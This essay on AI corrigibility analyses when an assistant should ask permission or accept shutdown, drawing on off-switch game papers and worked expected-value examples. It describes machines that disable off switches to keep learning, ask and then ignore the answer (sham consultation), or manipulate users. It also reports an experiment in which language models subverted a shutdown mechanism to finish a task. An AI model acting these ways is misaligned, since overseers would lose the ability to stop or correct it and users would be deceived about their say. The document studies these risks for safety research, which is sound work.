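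*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets zero. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average, because her veto removes the bad outcomes.

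Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally when the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones. Asking is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Even a confident machine gains a little by asking. If Rob's range for the hotel is −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5 and booking without asking is worth 40.

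These gains are instrumental, so they shrink as the machine becomes more certain. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, asking her can be worse than acting without asking. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

They also point out that a machine could know exactly what a person wants and still lack a fact about the world. The flight assistant may know all the traveller's tastes without knowing that her meeting has moved to Porto. It still has something to learn until it knows both her tastes and the relevant facts.

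### Once the machine has learned all it can

Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer, but also a reason to learn more. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has that reason to defer. This is the *problem of fully updated deference*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised against the assistance-game approach. A machine that foresees the end of its learning may also resist being switched off earlier, because staying on would let it finish learning and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a version of this, in which a machine that can learn about a person's wishes from something other than her use of the off switch may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

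In simulations by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (*Should Robots be Obedient?*, 2017), a robot inferred a simulated person's preferences from her orders, some of which were mistaken. As it learned, it obeyed her less and less, until it followed only the orders that were right. She was better off than with a robot that always obeyed, as long as the robot's model of her was correct.

Freedman and Gleave describe another difficulty, which arises with repeated decisions, in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. Suppose a machine has 100 rounds to play and two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to switch off. It has learned that the first action is bad, but the second might be good, so it does better by staying on and proposing the second. The problem goes away if the person can also answer "wait", because "switch off" then means that they want neither action.

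The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell. Russell argued that a well-designed machine starts with a broad range of possible human values, never rules out the true ones, and acts cautiously and asks permission while uncertain. Even if it ended up with values 0.1 percent off, he said, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of what they could have had, probably far more than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. Its best guess at that point could be very far from what people want.

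The post's author concludes that they disagree mainly about whether a machine can end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. If that can't happen, people still get the right results when a machine stops asking and lose only *d*, but if it can, they may lose much more.

### How large *d* has to be

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The user reliably approves good actions and refuses bad ones, and asking her subtracts 1 from the value.

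acting = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

asking = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, before the cost

Asking adds 2 in value and subtracts 1, so the machine asks. When the probability that the action is good reaches 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 before the 1 is subtracted, so the machine acts without asking. It stops asking at 0.95, well before it is certain.

Now suppose the machine is certain that the action is good, and the user wrongly refuses good actions 5 percent of the time, perhaps because she misreads the message. Asking then loses 0.5 on average, in addition to the cost of 1. The machine asks only if *d* is greater than 1.5. In general, a machine that is certain asks if

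*d* > (chance of a wrong refusal × value of the action) + cost of asking

The table applies this to larger stakes and a more careful user. For illustration, it sets *d* at 5 percent of the action's value, based on the average in Freundt and colleagues' lottery experiment.

| Value of the action | Wrong refusals | *d* must exceed | *d* at 5% of the value | Does the machine ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
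| 10 | 5% | 1.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 10 | 2% | 1.2 | 0.5 | No |
| 1,000 | 5% | 51 | 50 | No, just |
| 1,000 | 2% | 21 | 50 | Yes |

A learned *d* can give a machine a reason to ask even when it has nothing left to learn. But that reason is limited, and a small change in the user's error rate can be enough to outweigh it.

Whether higher stakes make the machine ask more or less depends on how *d* grows with the value of the action. If *d* is always 5 percent of that value and people wrongly refuse 2 percent of the time, the machine asks about any action worth more than about 33. If *d* is instead fixed at, say, 5, the machine asks about small matters but stops asking once the action is worth 200 or more. That is the opposite of what most people want, since pilots, patients and users of software agents have all tended to want more say over serious matters. People in the Zurich experiment did value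 control more as the payoffs grew, but nobody knows whether that continues for stakes as large as a house or a career.

The example also assumes that people make mistakes equally often whatever is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little depends on the answer. Under their formula, a user who wrongly refuses an action worth 10 in 5 percent of cases would refuse one worth 20 in only about 0.3 percent, and would practically never refuse one worth 1,000. The bar for the largest action would then fall from 51 to about 1, so a *d* that is tiny relative to the stakes would be enough. Real people probably fall between these two assumptions, because a user may misread a message about a house as easily as one about a flight.

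*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models human error in another way. According to Benavoli and colleagues, it treats an irrational person as someone who picks whatever is worst for her, which they reasonably call unrealistic.

The machine also has to estimate how often the user is wrong, and it may overestimate this. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone who chooses between options she cannot compare may choose differently each time, and so will look irrational to a machine. Suppose the traveller books a cheap early flight one week and an expensive late one the next because neither seems better to her overall. An assistant that counts one of these choices as a mistake will trust her refusals less than it should.

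In Neth's version of the hotel example, with the range of −10 to 90, Rob should book without asking if more than about 1.2 percent of Alice's answers are misleading. At 5 percent, asking is worth 38.45, compared with 40 for booking, so *d* would have to exceed 1.55 even if asking had no other drawback. Neth adds that some machines might not value information. A machine designed to give special weight to worst cases may avoid evidence that could mislead it, and so may one that isn't sure it will interpret the evidence correctly. A positive *d* would also give these machines a reason to ask, because it rewards asking even when they learn nothing from the answer.

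It does nothing for people whose *d* is negative. The right-hand side of the formula is never negative, so a machine that knew best would never ask them. For flights, they would presumably prefer this. But a person who hates answering questions may still want to be able to stop the machine, and a learner that has measured only her dislike of questions could easily miss that.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

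So far the person has known whether the action was good, apart from occasional mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and her AI assistant has written code for one of the two. All four combinations are equally likely. She knows only which system she has, and the assistant knows only which code it wrote. Not running the code is worth zero, and running it is worth the following.

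| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, and the average result is worth 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code can do little harm, and she now knows that any code she is asked about is new. An assistant can therefore have a good reason not to ask even a perfectly rational person.

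Adding *d* can reverse this, because the selective assistant asks half as often and so provides only half as much *d*. Always asking is better overall if *d* exceeds the burden of answering by more than 1.5.

A better solution is for the assistant to say what it knows when it asks. Garber and colleagues prove that if a machine can tell a rational person everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to that person without making the result worse. In this example the average rises to 2, because she runs the code only when it is compatible. Conversely, if she can tell the machine everything she knows, it never has to leave the decision to her, which is fully updated deference again.

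How often a machine asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves people. In a variant of the example with three operating systems, the assistant should ask less often when the user is told exactly which version she has, yet the average result improves from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues caution that their payoffs may leave out some of what people care about, and *d* is one of the things missing.

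### Asking and then ignoring the answer

A machine that learned *d* from ratings of how heard people felt could earn it without giving them any power. It would ask, wait for an answer, and do what it had already decided to do. For a machine that is certain it is right, the two kinds of consultation compare as follows:

real consultation = (1 − chance of a wrong refusal) × value of the action + *d* − cost

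sham consultation = value of the action + *d* − cost

The machine would rate sham consultation above honest consultation whenever the user might wrongly refuse. If the action is worth 1,000 and users wrongly refuse 5 percent of the time, the sham is better by 50. The machine would also ask more readily, because *d* would have to exceed only 1, the loss from asking, instead of 51. It might well seem more considerate to its users than an honest machine. Users might stop answering if they found out, as the Dutch employees did with managers who only pretended to listen, but that risk would not deter a machine that expected to keep up the pretence.

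Neth draws a similar distinction between deferring to a person and learning what she thinks. If Rob can hear Alice's answer before choosing, asking never makes the expected result worse. But when 2 percent of her answers are misleading, Rob is confident enough about the hotel to book it whatever she says. Neth calls this kind of incentive to ask "cold comfort".

A machine that learns people's values would need to learn that they want their answers to count. Ratings of feeling heard cannot show this. People's willingness to pay to choose is better evidence, at least about the right to decide, because the participants who paid to choose a lottery got the one they chose.

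### When the machine has learned the wrong values

Suppose the machine is certain that an action is worth 1,000 when it is really worth −1,000. If it expects the user to refuse wrongly 5 percent of the time, a *d* of 50 is too small and it acts without asking. If it expects 2 percent, it asks, and she can stop it. Whether she gets that chance therefore depends on the expected rate of wrong refusals, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the action is. The machine may also be wrong about *d*, since it learned *d* by the same method as everything else.

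Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed scenarios in which a machine loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command because its model of human values contains errors a programmer might make. *Human Control* (2023) reported that no existing algorithm gave a system an incentive to accept corrections across a range of plausible simple examples.

A model that leaves out something a person cares about can be worse than one that includes irrelevant things. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeyed too little with the first kind of model and obeyed more with the second. If an assistant's model covers price and departure time but not the traveller's dislike of one airport, her refusals will look like mistakes. With one common method of estimating preferences, a robot should follow nearly every first order it receives. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that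 if it would disobey one, its model is probably missing something and it should be more obedient.

A person may be unable to correct even a very simple machine. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes, and the robot has to guess which one she wants. Two blocks are already stacked. The only sensible next move for the shape she wants is to put a block beside them, but for the other shape, putting it on top is equally sensible.

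Suppose the robot starts out 70 percent sure that she wants the other shape. She puts her block beside the stack. The robot reasons that she would certainly do this if she wanted her actual shape, and would do it half the time if she wanted the other:

chance that she wants her actual shape = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46 percent

The robot still assigns the other shape a higher probability and completes it. It would have done the same if she had put her block on top. Whenever it starts with a probability above two-thirds for the wrong shape, she can't prevent the mistake with any move of the blocks.

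Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. Only one of the two moves is useful for her shape, so making it clearly signals which shape she wants, and she can correct the robot however confident it was. The method works for a particular class of problems and requires that the shape she wants be among those the robot considers. Asking her would also have worked, but a robot confident enough in its guess expects to gain little from asking and would ask only if it had learned a *d* greater than the cost.

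### Serving what people want now

In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano argues that a machine can be corrigible, or open to correction, without these delicate calculations. His proposed machine serves people's short-term preferences, including their preference that it accept correction. When its overseer presses the off button, it turns off because she wants it to, whether or not her action has taught it anything. If she is unhappy with how readily it accepts correction, it has by definition misunderstood what she wants.

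This makes the size of *d* much less important. Take the user from the last section who doesn't care about choosing but distrusts her assistant. A machine that pursued only the best results for her, and knew it was right, would have no reason to ask, but one that served her present wishes would ask because she wanted it to, whatever her reason. Even if *d* were zero for everybody, the second machine would still consult anyone who wanted to be consulted. The drawback is that it would keep interrupting people whose distrust was mistaken until they changed their minds.

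Christiano also thinks this kind of machine is less sensitive to errors. A machine can predict that a person wants it to turn off when she presses the button, and doesn't want it to lie to her, long before it understands her values in detail. But a machine that accepts correction only as a means to her long-term values could become her adversary if it is slightly wrong about them.

This argument is more convincing for stopping than for asking. Nearly everybody who presses an off button wants the machine to stop, but people differ greatly in how often they want to be asked, and their behaviour is a poor guide to this preference. Christiano also claims only that the machine will accept correction *if we want it to*, so someone who has switched off approval requests out of impatience will get what she wants, including its risks. He accepts that a learned willingness to be corrected can fail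 in unfamiliar situations, so it does not adequately protect against failures of learning.

AI alignment researchers have also disagreed about whether a machine should treat autonomy as one value among others or as a separate safeguard. On the first view, a machine that learns people's values well will respect their autonomy as much as they want it to, so there is no reason to impose more on them. Others reply that the same argument would make an off switch unnecessary, and people want one in case the machine has learned their values wrongly. A machine that had to respect autonomy would also be less likely to manipulate people into wanting something easier to provide, because manipulation usually involves fooling them.

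Defenders of the first view can answer that the two cases differ. People probably value autonomy partly for its own sake, but they want an off switch only to protect other things they value. A machine that was confident it could give them everything else they wanted would therefore keep respecting their autonomy, but might ignore the off switch. This is a fair point about what such a machine would learn, but it also supports having a safeguard, because people would need the off switch if the machine's confidence were misplaced.

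### A rule that the machine cannot outweigh

Designers could instead make deference a fixed constraint. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference first and ordinary usefulness last. The machine scores +1 on deference if it waits for the person and −1 if it acts without her, and this score is weighted so heavily that nothing it gains by acting can make up for the loss.

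In the worked example, if no action could be worth more than 1,000, a fixed bonus of 1,002 for asking would also make the machine ask, even if it expected the user to refuse every time. A learned *d* is only one term in a sum, so a large enough value elsewhere in the sum can outweigh it. The constraint still applies if the machine has misjudged what an action is worth. It also does not depend on how much people enjoy being asked, which is an advantage for anyone who sees consultation as a right.

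But if people wrongly refuse 5 percent of the time, a machine that always asks loses an average of 50 on each action worth 1,000, plus the cost of asking. It also keeps questioning people who would pay to be left alone. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up each mug, and they consider such a robot practically useless.

Deference also does not guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that a machine can defer perfectly and still leave people worse off, or benefit them without deferring at all. His design guarantees a benefit on average, but only if the person stops the machine whenever she has reason to expect its action to do more harm than good. Most testers of Anthropic's coding agent failed to do this when they approved a clearly dangerous command.

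Benavoli and colleagues propose a narrower constraint. In their model, an instruction to shut down takes priority over the machine's task, however large the benefit of evading it. Until the person gives that instruction, the machine can work without asking. This protects her power to stop it without burdening her with questions, so it also suits people whose *d* is negative.

Writing such a rule into a model's instructions is not enough to ensure that the model follows it. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several leading language models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt contains the developer's instructions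 and is supposed to take precedence.

Being able to stop the assistant also does little for a traveller who likes to be asked, because it may have booked the 9:40 before she knows about it. A designer could combine a fixed rule that the assistant must stop whenever the traveller tells it to with a learned *d* that determines how often it asks her first. If the assistant got *d* wrong, it would ask her too many questions or too few, but she could still stop it.
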